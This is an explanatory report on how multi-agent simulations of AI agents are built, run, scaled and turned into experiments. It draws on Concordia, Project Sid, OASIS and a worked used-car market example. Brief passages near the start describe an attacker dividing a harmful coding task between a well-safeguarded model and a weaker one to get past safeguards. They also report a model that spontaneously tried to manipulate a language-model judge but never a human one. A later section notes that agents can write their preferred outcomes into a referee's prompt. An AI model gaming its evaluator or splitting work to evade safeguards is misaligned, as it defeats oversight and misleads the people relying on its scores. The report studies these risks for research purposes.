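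*Commitment and trust* require a way for agents to bind themselves, such as a deposit they lose if they break a promise, and lasting identities to which a reputation can attach. The same features can also aid extortion, since victims are more likely to pay a ransomware gang that can guarantee to restore their data. An environment with enforceable promises therefore also allows credible threats, and measuring only cooperation in it would be a mistake.

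*Multi-agent security* calls for adversaries, something worth attacking, and a mixture of models. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which an attacker divided harmful tasks between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker one with fewer. On one task, writing code with security holes, each model alone succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, while the two together succeeded 43 per cent of the time. This weakness could not have appeared in a population of identical agents.

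An adversary may emerge without the experimenter planting one. Hammond and colleagues trained a small model on documents that mentioned a trick for manipulating language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. Without being told to, it tried the trick in 4 per cent of cases when it expected another language model to do the scoring, but never when it expected a human judge.

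*Emergent agency*, in which a group acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has, is the hardest risk factor to provide for, and the only one without a case study in the report. It presumably needs many agents with different abilities, freedom to divide up work, and time, but nobody knows how many agents or how much time. Hammond and colleagues note that experiments with many copies of a model are very expensive, and that it is difficult to build sandboxes realistic enough for their lessons to transfer. The group that formed in the 2026 OpenAI evaluation is probably a better example than any they had, but it formed by accident.

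### A used-car market with the parts removed

A market makes it easier to see what each ingredient does. Suppose 50 agents sell used cars for their owners and 50 others shop for buyers. Each seller knows the true condition of its car, and every agent has a secret limit on the price it will accept. Listed prices are public, but agents can also send private messages. Agents keep their names and memories from day to day and can change their prices at any time. Sellers can offer binding warranties, and the platform fines dishonest sellers. Once a simulated month, principals replace the lowest earners with copies of the highest earners. A few agents belong to criminals who are using the market for something other than trading cars.

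The table removes these parameters one at a time and leaves the rest in place.

| Parameter | Setting after removal | Behaviour that can no longer occur |
|---|---|---|
| Separate profits | All agents share one pot | Cheating for private gain. Mix-ups remain, such as two buyers pursuing one car |
| Hidden condition | Buyers can see every fault | Successful lies about a car's condition |
| Secret price limits | All limits are public | Bluffing about limits, and sales lost because one side misjudged the other |
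| Scarcity | Every buyer can have any car | Bidding wars and hoarding |
| Private messages | Agents see only public listings | Secret price-fixing agreements and private rumours |
| Names and memory | Agents start each day afresh under new names | Reputation, revenge and loyalty |
| Repricing | Prices stay fixed throughout the run | Price spirals and crashes |
| Warranties | No promise is binding | Guarantees that a stranger can rely on |
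| Fines | The platform never punishes anyone | Deterrence, and tricks to avoid punishment |
| Replacement | The same agents stay throughout | The spread of a trait through copying |
| Criminals | Every principal wants to trade | Attacks by outsiders. Ordinary sellers may still lie |
| Large population | One buyer and one seller | Competition, herding and collusion between sellers |

Some removals have effects that the table cannot show. Take the hidden condition of the cars, and suppose that a car worth v to its owner is worth 1.5v to a buyer, with v spread evenly between $0 and $10,000. If buyers can see the condition of each car, every car can change hands at a price that suits both sides. If they cannot, all cars must sell at the same price, p. Only owners whose cars are worth p or less to them will sell, so the average car on offer is worth p/2 to its owner. To a buyer it is worth

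1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p

On average, buyers therefore lose a quarter of what they pay, and more if the price is above $10,000. Sensible buyers will leave, so no cars will sell, even though every sale could have benefited both sides. This is a version of the market failure that the economist George Akerlof described in 1970 and that Hammond and colleagues use to explain information asymmetry.

A warranty can keep a market working when only sellers know the condition of their cars. If a seller commits to refunding the difference when a car turns out worse than described, a buyer can believe the description. Removing one parameter at a time is therefore misleading. When warranties are available, revealing the cars' condition changes little, so a researcher might conclude that private information is harmless, even though the same change would take a market without warranties from no trade to brisk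 trade. To detect this interaction, the researcher has to remove private information and warranties separately and then together.

Removing private messages prevents secret agreements, but sellers can still collude tacitly by watching one another's listings and learning that undercutting a rival leads to a price war. The programs at the German petrol stations set prices from data such as past prices and information about competitors. To prevent tacit collusion, the builder would also have to hide the listings or erase the sellers' memories.

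The builder cannot remove what the agents already know from training. A language model's training data contains many descriptions of used-car dealers, most of them negative. A buyer's agent may therefore suspect a seller that has no means of deceiving it, just as Smallville's residents made assumptions about the dormitory bathroom. Replacing the cars with an invented product would weaken these associations but make the environment somewhat less realistic.

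### The case for leaving things out

Many agent-based modellers would object that this car market is too complicated. A common motto in their field is KISS, short for "keep it simple, stupid", and they hold that a researcher who cannot explain what happens inside a model cannot use it to explain anything else. Schelling's model, for example, needed only a handful of coins and one rule. The car market has twelve parameters that can each be present or absent, which gives 2¹², or 4,096, versions. Running each version 20 times would take 81,920 runs.

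Extra parts also make a successful simulation less informative, because each one adds more of what Epstein called candidate explanations. If prices in the car market collapse, the cause might be distrust, copied behaviour, a criminal's message or some combination. Supporters of richer simulations accept much of this. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that causes become harder to identify as a model gets more complex, and Hammond and colleagues say the basic difficulty is making a simulation realistic enough to predict anything but simple enough to analyse.

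The usual objection to a minimal model is that its designer decides in advance which causes can matter. Schelling's board had no incomes and no organised discrimination, so it could show that segregation was possible without them but not how much they contributed to it in any real city. Simulations of AI agents raise a further difficulty, because the language model is itself under study. Replacing it with a one-line rule makes the simulation easy to explain, but researchers may no longer learn much about AI agents from it.

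The joint funders favor richer simulations. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* excludes "toy systems" from funding, including simple auctions and repeated games with a fixed set of moves. It makes an exception for applicants who have a credible method for extending the results to agents that use language, tools and lasting memory in realistic environments.

This is a decision about priorities, and small experiments can still be informative. Ten of the thirteen case studies in Hammond and colleagues' report are experiments, and several involve only two or three models and a single task. The driving test and the divided attack both revealed failures that tests of one model would miss, and neither needed a society. But none of the thirteen shows emergent agency among advanced agents, which a small experiment would probably miss.

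The modellers' objection is stronger against rich worlds than against rich agents, because a researcher can simplify a world but cannot reduce an advanced language model to a few readable rules. The researcher can start with a bare world and add one part at a time, as Epstein and Axtell did in Sugarscape. Each part then needs a reason to be there, such as a risk that cannot appear without it. However, a null result in a bare world can be ambiguous. If 50 sellers in a bare market never collude, they may be disinclined to, or the market may lack something that collusion requires, and the researcher will have to add more parts to find out which.

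## How does such a simulation run, and how large can it be?

After choosing what a world will contain, a builder needs a program to move it forward in time. Most such programs divide time into steps and repeat the same cycle in each one. The details of that cycle can change the results even when the agents stay the same, and they largely determine how many agents the simulation can run.

### One step of the cycle

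In outline, the program looks like this:

```
for each step t:
    for each agent scheduled to act:
        observation = the part of the state the agent can see
        memories    = the k stored memories that fit it best
        proposal    = model(instructions, memories, observation)
    outcomes = resolve(state, all proposals)
    state    = update(state, outcomes)
    log(t, observations, memories, proposals, outcomes, state)
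```

Two equations describe the same cycle. The first covers an agent's choice and the second covers the change in the world:

aᵢ(t) ~ πᵢ(oᵢ(t), mᵢ(t))

s(t + 1) = U(s(t), R(s(t), a₁(t), …, a_N(t)))

Here s(t) is the complete state of the world at step t, and N is the number of agents. Agent i receives the observation oᵢ(t) and retrieves the memories mᵢ(t). Its policy πᵢ, usually a language model with a prompt, assigns a probability to each possible action, and ~ means the program draws the action aᵢ(t) at random according to those probabilities. The rule R turns all the proposed actions into outcomes. The function U applies the outcomes to the state, along with any changes that no agent caused, such as an offer expiring at midnight.

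Suppose two buyers in the used-car market both offer $4,000 for the last estate car. Each offer is valid by itself, since both buyers saw the car on sale. R has to pick a winner, and U then transfers the car to the winner and the money to the seller. The other buyer learns from its next observation that the car is sold.

In *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a version of this cycle that first freezes the state, so that every agent chooses its action based on the same snapshot. The program checks each proposed action against the snapshot and then settles conflicts among those that pass. If a model's reply contains no valid action, the program asks once for a correction and records the agent as idle if that fails too. The log should mark these cases, because an agent that failed to answer properly could otherwise be mistaken for a cautious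 one. Such failures made up about 0.035 per cent of decisions in 30 runs with language models.

A complete log lets a researcher replay a run without calling the model again. In twelve runs with scripted agents, Chen and colleagues' replay program rebuilt all 156 saved states exactly. It also caught all 1,332 errors the researchers had planted in the logs, but it could detect missing final steps only by using a separate record of how each run ended. To learn what would have happened under a different rule, the researcher has to run the model again, and the model may answer even an identical prompt differently.

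### Concordia and its game master

Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind, bases its version of the cycle on tabletop games such as Dungeons & Dragons, where players say what their characters try to do and a "game master" says what happens. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) describes Concordia's game master, a program that uses a language model. Agents state their intentions in plain English ("Alex makes breakfast"). The game master keeps the world consistent, tells agents what they can observe, decides what their actions do and settles conflicts between them.

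Each agent in Concordia consists of small modules, called components, that each contribute a piece of text, such as "Alice is at work". Some components summarise memories, which Concordia stores and retrieves much as Smallville did. Others are ordinary code, such as a hunger component that counts calories. The program joins these texts into one prompt, and the model then generates the agent's next action.

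The game master also consists of components, which describe the state of the world. When Alice's turn comes, they update and send her an observation. She replies with an attempted action. The game master then assembles its description of the world, reasons about the attempt and writes an *event statement*, for example "Alice went to the grocery store and met Bob in the cereal aisle". In the notation of the paper,

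e(t) ~ p(· | f(z(t)), a(t))

where e(t) is the event, p is the language model, z(t) is the text from the game master's components, f turns that text into a prompt, and a(t) is what Alice tried to do. The components then update again in light of the event. One of them might tell Bob that he has met Alice, and another might end the episode.

Plain text is poorly suited to recording quantities such as bank balances, so an experimenter can declare them *grounded variables*, which ordinary code tracks. If Alice has $3,000 and tries to pay $5,000 for a car, the game master can reject the payment and tell her why. A simulated election would need grounded variables for votes, and a simulated fishery would need one for the remaining fish stock.

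### A language model or coded rules as referee

The main advantage of using a language model as referee is that it can rule on proposals the designer didn't foresee. For example, a buyer might offer $2,000 for a car and promise to repaint the seller's garage. A market program that accepts only prices would reject this offer, but a language model can let the seller consider it. This is a strong reason to use one when studying what agents will come up with.

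The disadvantage is that the referee's habits affect what happens in the simulated world. If the model has learned from fiction that quarrels end in reconciliation, apologies may work unrealistically well, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the agents are good at making peace. The referee may also allow an action one day and refuse it the next. Because an agent's text goes straight into the referee's prompt, an agent can write its preferred outcome into its action, as in "Alice sells the car and the buyer is delighted". In Hammond and colleagues' film-review experiment, the small model tried to manipulate a language-model judge, which suggests that some agents would learn to do this.

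Coded rules are exact, take little compute and work the same way every time. In Chen and colleagues' system, agents choose actions from a list, and nothing they write can add a new one. The drawback is that agents can do only what the designer thought to include.

Most recent work combines the two. In *Doing Things with Words* (2025), agents in Concordia answer a multiple-choice question about what to do, and the game master works out the effects. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) lets agents write freely but divides the run into fixed scenes, each with its own place, characters and events. Concordia's developers moved in this direction too. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes game masters that range from inventing freely to following hard-coded limits, often within one environment.

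A sensible division is for code to handle whatever the experiment measures, such as money, ownership or votes, and for the language model to referee everything else. The experimenter can also test the model's rulings separately by submitting the same action a hundred times and counting how often the ruling changes.

### Patterns that come from the simulator

An artefact is a pattern that the simulator produces but looks like the agents' behaviour. Turn order is a common source. If a program carries out each action as soon as the reply arrives, the agent that replies fastest wins every race, even if it is no better a competitor than the others.

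Chen and colleagues measured this effect with six scripted agents on a grid. They kept the agents' intentions fixed and tried all 720 orders in which six moves can arrive. Carrying out the moves one by one led to four different final arrangements when agents competed for the same square, and six when agents stood in a line and each wanted the square of the agent in front. Rules that treated the moves as simultaneous, with fixed priorities, gave the same arrangement for each setup regardless of the order.

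Simultaneous moves need a rule for conflicts, however, and a bad rule creates its own artefact, because it can make agents look incapable of queuing. In one task, six agents had 24 steps to reach their goals through a doorway. Only 31 per cent arrived when the program rejected every move into a contested square, compared with 90 per cent when it gave the square to one of the agents by random ticket. In another task, four agents had to visit a central square and return home. None finished under the rejection rule, but all finished under each of the four alternative rules.

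These scripted agents did not try to coordinate, but agents run by language models might respond to the jam by taking turns. Chen and colleagues also examined records of the 30 runs with language models. In the usable records, no two agents had made valid bids for the same square, so all five conflict rules gave identical positions. So the effect of the conflict rule on language-model societies is unknown, though it should matter most in worlds with scarce resources.

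A program can also let in too many agents at once. Four agents may each apply for a single free place, and the program may accept them all because each application is valid against the snapshot. An older version of Chen and colleagues' program overfilled the place in all 72 tests where demand exceeded capacity. In a market, a program with the same error would sell one car to four buyers.

By default, Concordia gives agents their turns in a random order within each step. It can also run the turns concurrently, which is much faster, but Vezhnevets and colleagues warned in the 2023 paper that this often leads to inconsistencies. The 2025 version offers separate engines for simultaneous moves, for turns and for agents that can act at any time. The right choice depends on what the simulation represents. Simultaneous moves suit sealed bids, for example, and turns suit conversation, although *Think-Before-Speak*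 (2026) argues that even in conversation, strict turn-taking restricts the flow of information and interrupts the agents' reasoning.

Limited memory causes subtler problems. An agent that borrowed $50 may fail to repay it because the program did not retrieve its memory of the loan, and the record of payments would make the agent look dishonest. *ODD+LLM* (2026), a standard for describing such simulations, therefore treats the description "top-ranked memories" as incomplete unless the report says how many are retrieved. It also asks for the prompt's length limit, what the program drops first when the prompt is too long, and when each agent acts.

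The way an environment presents information can limit how large a group can be and still reach agreement. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) showed models a list of other agents' opinions and measured how readily they joined the majority. As the list grew, GPT-4o became worse at spotting a narrow majority, and Itkin estimated that groups of more than about 900 would fail to reach consensus. Adding the totals to the prompt removed the limit. A researcher who varied only the number of agents would probably have wrongly attributed the limit to group size itself, rather than to the model's difficulty counting opinions in a long list.

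Errors can also spread from one agent to another. *Project Sid* (2024), a report by the company Altera, gives the example of an agent, Abby, whose speech and actions come from separate model calls. When Bob asks her for a pickaxe, one call produces the reply "Sure thing!" while the other makes her go exploring. Bob then tries to mine with a pickaxe he never received. In a world with coded rules, his attempt fails and exposes the error. A language model acting as referee might mistakenly describe him striking rock, and the simulation would then continue as if he had the pickaxe.

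### What a run costs

AI companies charge for models by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose that 1,000 agents each take 100 steps a day for 15 days, and that a step uses 5,000 tokens for the instructions, memories, observation and reply:

1,000 × 100 × 15 × 5,000 = 7.5 billion tokens

At one dollar per million tokens, a run costs $7,500. An experiment with four conditions and 20 runs per condition takes 80 runs and costs $600,000. If a language-model referee uses as many tokens per action as the agent does, both costs double.

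Actual prices can be much lower. In July 2026, Itkin reported paying $0.44 for 3,000 decisions by a DeepSeek model and $0.67 for 6,000. At those rates, the 1.5 million decisions in the example would cost about $170 to $220 a run, or $13,000 to $18,000 for all 80 runs. But each of Itkin's queries was a single question about one household's month, probably far shorter than 5,000 tokens and without an accumulated history, so these figures are best treated as a lower bound for simple agents on a cheap model.

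When agents communicate, the total grows faster than the population. If each of the 1,000 agents writes one 50-token message per step and reads everyone else's, each must read about 50,000 tokens, ten times its allowance. Doubling the population would double both the number of readers and the amount each one reads. Large simulations therefore need a way to select what each agent sees, and that selection influences what the population does.

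Time is also a constraint. If the model takes two seconds to answer, 1.5 million calls in sequence take 35 days. If all 1,000 agents run in parallel, the same calls take about 50 minutes, provided the servers can handle the load. Better scheduling also helps, without simplifying the agents. *ScaleSim* (2026) predicts when each agent will next need the model, for example by dividing the distance between two agents by their walking speed, and uses the prediction to manage the servers' memory.

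### Project Sid

In Project Sid, every agent did its own thinking. Altera put the agents in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things, so the game's code determined the effects of their actions. The agents acted in real time rather than in turns. Each ran about ten modules in parallel, for tasks such as memory, speech and setting goals. A central controller in each agent made the main decisions and passed them to the other modules, so that the agent's words would match its actions.

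In one experiment, 30 agents with the same personality and the same goal of building an efficient village took up different occupations, including farmer, miner and guard. When the researchers removed the module that tracked other agents' intentions, the roles became alike and did not last. This happened across repeated simulations, so it is fairly good evidence that the division of labour depended on agents tracking one another's intentions.

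The tax experiment is more persuasive because it changed the rule directly. Twenty-five agents had to put 20 per cent of their possessions in a community chest at regular intervals, while three others campaigned for or against taxes. Halfway through, the agents voted on amendments. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, the new law lowered the rate to between 5 and 10 per cent, and average payments fell from 20 to 9 per cent. When the researchers kept the law fixed whatever the agents wanted, payments stayed the same, so the campaigners affected payments through the law. The researchers supplied the voting system, so the experiment tests how agents use an institution but not whether they could create one.

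The largest run that Altera analysed had 500 agents, 20 of them priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion. The researchers counted an agent as a direct convert if it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert if it said "pasta" or "spaghetti", so an agent that complained about the Pastafarian priests would have counted. The number of converts rose throughout more than two hours of simulation, but it couldn't have fallen, because agents never lost their convert status. This single run shows that talk of the religion spread, but not that agents came to believe in it.

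Altera also tried more than 1,000 agents, but they overloaded the Minecraft server and sporadically stopped responding, a problem that cheaper tokens would not have fixed.

### Waking a few agents at a time

A simulation can save money by letting most agents do nothing in most steps. *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a simulator of social media, used this method to reach one million agents. It gave agents 21 possible actions, such as posting, following and muting. A recommendation system chose the posts that each agent saw, and a "time engine" randomly chose which agents were active.

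The million-agent experiment lasted 60 steps of three minutes each. In each step, an ordinary agent had a 1 per cent chance of acting, while 196 "core" users with many followers had a 10 per cent chance. An ordinary agent therefore took 0.6 turns on average, and the chance that it never acted was

0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55

More than half the agents stayed silent throughout. The simulation took roughly 600,000 turns, whereas activating every agent at every step would have taken about 60 million. The experiment still occupied 24 high-end processors for up to a week, even though it used a fairly small model, Llama-3-8B.

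In that experiment, core users posted four true news stories and four false ones. On every topic, the false story led to more related posts than the true one. Yang and colleagues also compared smaller runs of the simulator with 198 real cascades of posts on X. The simulated cascades matched the real ones with an error of around 30 per cent, but their chains of reposts were too short. On a simulated Reddit, agents that saw a comment with one dislike tended to dislike it too, whereas people tended to correct the score upwards.

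Results changed with population size in some tests. An initial dislike on false posts had no visible effect with 100 agents but a clear one with 10,000. The opinions of the same 196 users also became more varied as the population grew from 196 to about 10,000. The number of agents may not be the only cause, because a larger population also writes more posts for the recommendation system to choose from.

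Sparse activation suits social media, where most users are inactive at any moment. When Yang and colleagues replaced realistic activity patterns with constant activity, the simulation matched real cascades less well. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026) likewise found that the timing of activation affects the network that forms. But sparse activation loses repeated contact between agents. An agent that acts at most once in a run can't build a reputation, keep a promise or take revenge, so a few hundred frequently active agents would be more useful for studying trust than a million that rarely act.

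### One answer for many agents

AgentTorch saves model calls by asking each question once for a whole group of similar agents. Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, used it to simulate 8.4 million residents of New York City during the COVID-19 pandemic. They call each group an archetype. For an archetype defined by age and sex, the program describes such a person and the current number of cases to the model, and asks whether this person would stay at home. It repeats the question to estimate a probability p:

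p ≈ (number of "yes" answers) ÷ (number of answers)

Every member of the group then makes its own random draw, with probability p of staying at home. With K archetypes and A possible decisions, the program needs K × A different queries at each step, however many agents there are. Ten archetypes and two decisions would require 20 queries, or 1,000 calls if the program repeated each query 50 times. Asking every resident separately would take 16.8 million calls.

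Members of a group differ in behavior only by chance, so an agent cannot refuse to deal with a particular seller because that seller once cheated it. Averaging over similar agents also removes rare individuals, and Granovetter's riot of 100 depended on one person with a threshold of 1. The method might work well for thousands of copies of one shopping assistant with the same instructions. As the copies accumulate different histories, they would need more archetypes, and the savings would shrink.

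### Small networks that evolve

A more radical option is to do without language models. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg et al., 2025) simulated more than 60,000 agents at once, each with its own neural network of 10,000 to 25,000 parameters. Llama-3-8B has at least 320,000 times as many. In the largest worlds, which had over a million squares, two million steps took about ten hours on a single processor, or about 18 milliseconds per step for the whole population.

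These agents have no memory and receive no reward. They need water, energy and a material called biomass, and those that gather enough can copy themselves with small random changes.

In one world, agents that wandered from the water onto a beach often could not find their way back. Their deaths there moved biomass from the water to the land until, in one example, the whole population starved. Agents with a compass evolved to walk inland to eat these deposits and return to the water to drink. This behaviour appeared in all four runs at each of the three largest map sizes, but less reliably on smaller maps, where populations were more likely to die out. Aaron Walsman, who led the work, explains in John (2026), *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, that an early accident is less likely to wipe out a large population, which also has more time to recover.

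The experiments are useful because researchers can repeat them with few resources and vary the size of the world directly. However, the agents can't talk, so they can't make contracts or argue about rules. The simulator also cancels both moves when two agents try to enter the same square. A similar rule jammed the doorway in Chen and colleagues' study, but here the agents choose their actions partly at random, which should help them get out of a deadlock.

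### Can a cheap model stand in for a strong one?

A *proxy model* is a smaller model that replaces a stronger one in a large simulation and takes less compute to run. It may be a small language model, a neural network trained on the stronger model's choices, or a formula with a few adjustable numbers. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) describes the most ambitious simulation by population. *APS* (2026) adapts a trained proxy from that line of work and notes that the proxy generally needs new training data whenever the stronger model, the prompt or the population changes.

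A proxy can make plausible individual choices and still produce the wrong group behaviour, so the population needs its own test. Itkin ran the most extensive such test. He collected a few hundred to a few thousand decisions from language models (mainly DeepSeek), fitted simple formulas to them, and ran populations of these formulas on a laptop. He then compared the results with published simulations.

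In the theory behind the test, the error from using an average agent depends on what agents perceive. If all sellers in a market react to the same public price index, their individual quirks largely cancel out, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of sellers. Going from 100 sellers to 10,000 cuts the error by a factor of ten. But if sellers get their news from five chat groups, everyone in a group shares the same misinformation, so the error falls only as the number of groups rises, not as more sellers join each group.

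Averaging also fails when a response is curved. If two agents perceive a signal as 1 and 3 and each responds with the square of what it perceives, their average response is (1 + 9) ÷ 2 = 5, but an average agent that perceives 2 responds with 4. Adding more agents doesn't remove that difference. Itkin found this problem in DeepSeek's decisions about whether to work, but hardly at all in its decisions about how much to spend.

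Most of his predictions about these errors held. The main ones held for 12 of the 13 sets of decisions, which came from models by five companies. The exception was the set from GPT-4o-mini, the smallest model tested, which is a concern because proxies are usually small models.

Matching a particular number was harder. In EconAgent, a simulated economy of language-model households, unemployment and inflation had a correlation of −0.62. The formula fitted to one DeepSeek model gave −0.67, while formulas fitted to two related models gave −0.78 and −0.84 under the same prompt. Asking the model to reason before answering made more difference than the choice of model. With plainly worded prompts, the correlation was −0.73 with reasoning and −0.43 without it. Turning off reasoning saves tokens, but in this case it would have weakened the simulated link between unemployment and inflation.

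A simulation can reproduce a real economic pattern without showing that its agents behave like people. EconAgent reproduced a known relation between unemployment and economic output, with a correlation of −0.92. When Itkin replaced the households' decisions about work with coin flips, the correlation was −0.998. The simulation calculates output almost directly from the number of people working, so any method of making those decisions would have reproduced the relation.

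AgentSociety, a simulated city of over 10,000 language-model agents, was the hardest kind of case. Its agents react to their neighbours and remember past exchanges, and their opinions polarise. In Itkin's reconstruction, a single average agent could not represent polarisation, because two opposed camps average out to the middle, so he had to model pairs of agents and their memories. Most of the polarisation disappeared when he removed the agents' memory of their own convictions, so a proxy with a shorter memory might fail to show that a society is divided.

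Itkin acknowledges that he has not yet run the strongest test, which is to run a simulation's original models and check whether the proxies reproduce its published result. His comparisons between models rely on fitted formulas, which may omit differences that full populations would show.

A researcher could start by running 100 agents with both the strong model and the proxy. At the prices assumed earlier, each run with the strong model costs $750, so 20 would cost $15,000. If the two populations behave differently, the proxy is unsuitable. If they behave alike, the larger simulation may still be inaccurate, because agents that met repeatedly among 100 may never meet twice among 100,000, and the proxy may respond to strangers differently from the strong model. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) gives the loss of repeated meetings as a reason why a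 mechanism that works in a small group can fail in a large one.

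## How is an experiment on a whole population designed?

Twenty runs of 100 agents include 2,000 agents, but for most questions about a society they provide only 20 independent observations. Agents in the same run read one another's messages, compete for the same goods and live through the same events. If one seller in the used-car market starts a price war, the other 49 may cut their prices too, and all 50 price cuts would then result from a single chance event.

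### Why the run is the unit of evidence

Biologists use the term pseudoreplication for the mistake of treating measurements from the same subject or group as independent. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* gives the example of an experiment with one treated rat and one untreated rat, with 100 brain cells examined from each. A test that treats the 200 cells as independent can't separate the effect of the treatment from the ordinary differences between two rats. An experiment that runs one agent society under each of two rules has the same problem.

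Researchers who assign treatments to whole classes or clinics correct for it with a formula, which *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* explains. Let N be the total number of agents, m the number in each run, and r the correlation between agents in the same run. If r is 0, agents from the same run are no more alike than agents from different runs. If r is 1, they are identical. Then

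effective sample size = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Ten runs of 100 agents with r = 0.5 give 1,000 ÷ 50.5, or about 20 independent observations. Putting 1,000 agents in each run would barely increase that number, because it cannot exceed the number of runs divided by r, which is 20 here. Splitting the original 1,000 agents into 100 runs of ten would raise it to about 182, provided r stayed the same and ten agents were enough for the behaviour being studied. In large runs, even a small r greatly reduces the number of independent observations. With r = 0.05, ten runs of 10,000 agents give about 200.

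The formula applies to averages of a property each agent has, such as its wealth or opinion. For a question about the whole group, such as whether the market crashed, each run gives one answer, so ten runs give ten.

Few researchers have measured the correlation r for language-model agents. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, had eight copies of one model discuss a budget for 30 rounds. The agents answered an unrelated ten-item personality questionnaire before and after the discussion. Estimates of r for the change in their answers ranged from −0.079 to 0.129. At the highest estimate, eight agents provided about as much information as four independent ones. The correlation was probably higher for their views on the budget itself. Since nobody knows r in advance, Zheng and colleagues recommend counting each interacting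 population as one replicate.

A small number of runs also limits the effects that a statistical test can detect. An exact permutation test counts how many ways of relabelling the runs would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. There are only 20 ways to split six runs into two groups of three, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Even a very large effect could not be significant at the usual 0.05 level. With four runs per condition, the minimum falls to about 0.03.

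### How much identical runs differ

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) put language-model agents in charge of a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier for 12 periods. In supply chains like this one, small swings in customer demand tend to become large swings in orders further up the chain. Amar measured this with the bullwhip ratio, the variance of a company's orders divided by the variance of customer demand.

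Amar then repeated games played by GPT-6 Luna with the same customers, prompts and settings. The factory's ratio rose from 6.9 to 113.4 in one game, and the supplier's rose about 17 times in another, from 8.0 to 134.2. With three games per condition, this variation was enough to change the conclusion about the effect of a fire at the supplier's plant. In the first round of games, the factory's average ratio was slightly lower with the fire than without it, although failed model calls had affected some of the games without a fire. In the second round, the fire appeared to multiply the average ratio by six.

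Other results vary less between repetitions. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested agents that bargain on behalf of a user, and its main success rate had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 percentage points across repetitions. That rate is an average over many separate negotiations, so an odd decision in one can't spread to the next, whereas an odd order in period 2 of a supply chain game affects everyone's stock for the rest of the game.

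A pilot study can show how many runs an experiment needs. If s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the smallest difference worth detecting, a common rule of thumb is

runs per condition ≈ 16 × (s ÷ d)²

This gives about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of size d. In Amar's second round, the supplier's ratio had a standard deviation of about 54 across the three games with a fire. Detecting a difference of 54 would take about 16 games per condition, and a difference of 27 would take 64. The rule is only approximate for such erratic outcomes, and three games give a poor estimate of the standard deviation, but the calculation shows that three games are far too few.

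### What the experimenter changes

The simplest design changes one factor, for example by raising the fine for lying in the used-car market from $100 to $1,000. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) changed only the text of a company announcement in a simulated stock market with 15 trading agents, five on each of three models. When an announcement of layoffs included explanations as well as facts, the Mistral agents' share of orders rose from 17.5 to 57.4 per cent, although they remained a third of the population.

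Changing only one thing is harder than it looks. In a second study, Li and Bandyopadhyay kept the facts the same and added one favourable and one unfavourable comment. This also made the text longer, and they acknowledge that without a neutral text of equal length they can't tell whether the comments or the added length caused any effect.

Another design removes a component. Zheng and colleagues switched off the module that turned conversations into structured memories and gave the agents verbatim excerpts instead. If the module had caused the agents' questionnaire answers to drift, removing it should have reduced the drift. The drift grew in both scenarios, which suggests the module had been steadying the agents. With three runs per condition, the smallest possible p-value was 0.10. Removing the module also meant adding the excerpts, so the experiment compared two kinds of memory.

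A researcher can also plant a minority, as in the naming game, where a few agents keep using a different name from everyone else. In the used-car market, the researcher might replace 0, 2, 5 or 10 of the 50 sellers with agents that always disclose faults, then measure honesty only among the others, because including the planted sellers would raise the average even if the others did not change. The minority's position matters too. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation. When supporters of regulation held the best-connected positions, 76 per cent of interactions were between like-minded agents, compared with 69 per cent when opponents held them. A planted minority should therefore get random positions, unless position is the factor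 under study.

A shock is a sudden event during the run. Amar's shock was a fire that destroyed the supplier's stock in period 5 and stopped its production until the end of period 7. Orders might have changed over those periods anyway, so Amar also ran games without a fire. A second comparison used scripted companies. When every company ordered what its customer had ordered, the fire hardly affected the three companies below the supplier. Under a textbook inventory rule, the fire roughly tripled the swings further up the chain, so larger swings after a fire are not unique to language models.

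### Two futures from one saved state

In the most precise design, a researcher saves the complete state of a run, copies it and changes one event in one of the copies. For example, a false rumour about one seller might appear on day 30 of the used-car market in one copy but not in the other. Both copies have the same deals and grudges from the first 30 days, so differences in history can't explain a later difference in sales. The researcher can also return to a rare moment, such as the day before a crash, as often as necessary.

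The copy must include the agents' memories and histories as well as the visible world. *WhatIf* (2026), a system for exploring large agent simulations, saves the agents' positions, decisions, messages, prompt histories and counts of what they have been exposed to after every round. In *SocioVerse2* (2026), each agent in a branch resumes with the same memories it had in the original run. If copying lost some memories, the agents' later behaviour might reflect that loss rather than the rumour.

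*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes a physics simulator in which a restored copy develops exactly as the original did unless the researcher disturbs it. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies of an agent society diverge even when undisturbed. A different word in one message may change the reply, then a sale, and eventually the price of every car.

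Fixing the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, doesn't fully solve this. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* reports that a widely used program for running models can give different results from the same seed when it processes several prompts together. According to *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), even the output of a model that always picks the most probable word can depend on which other prompts are in the batch, and exact repetition requires processing one prompt at a time. That would be very slow for a large population, and customers of a commercial model usually can't arrange it. Even then, the futures would be guaranteed to match only until the rumour appears. After that, one market may have more messages than the other, and the two runs would then use the same random numbers for different choices.

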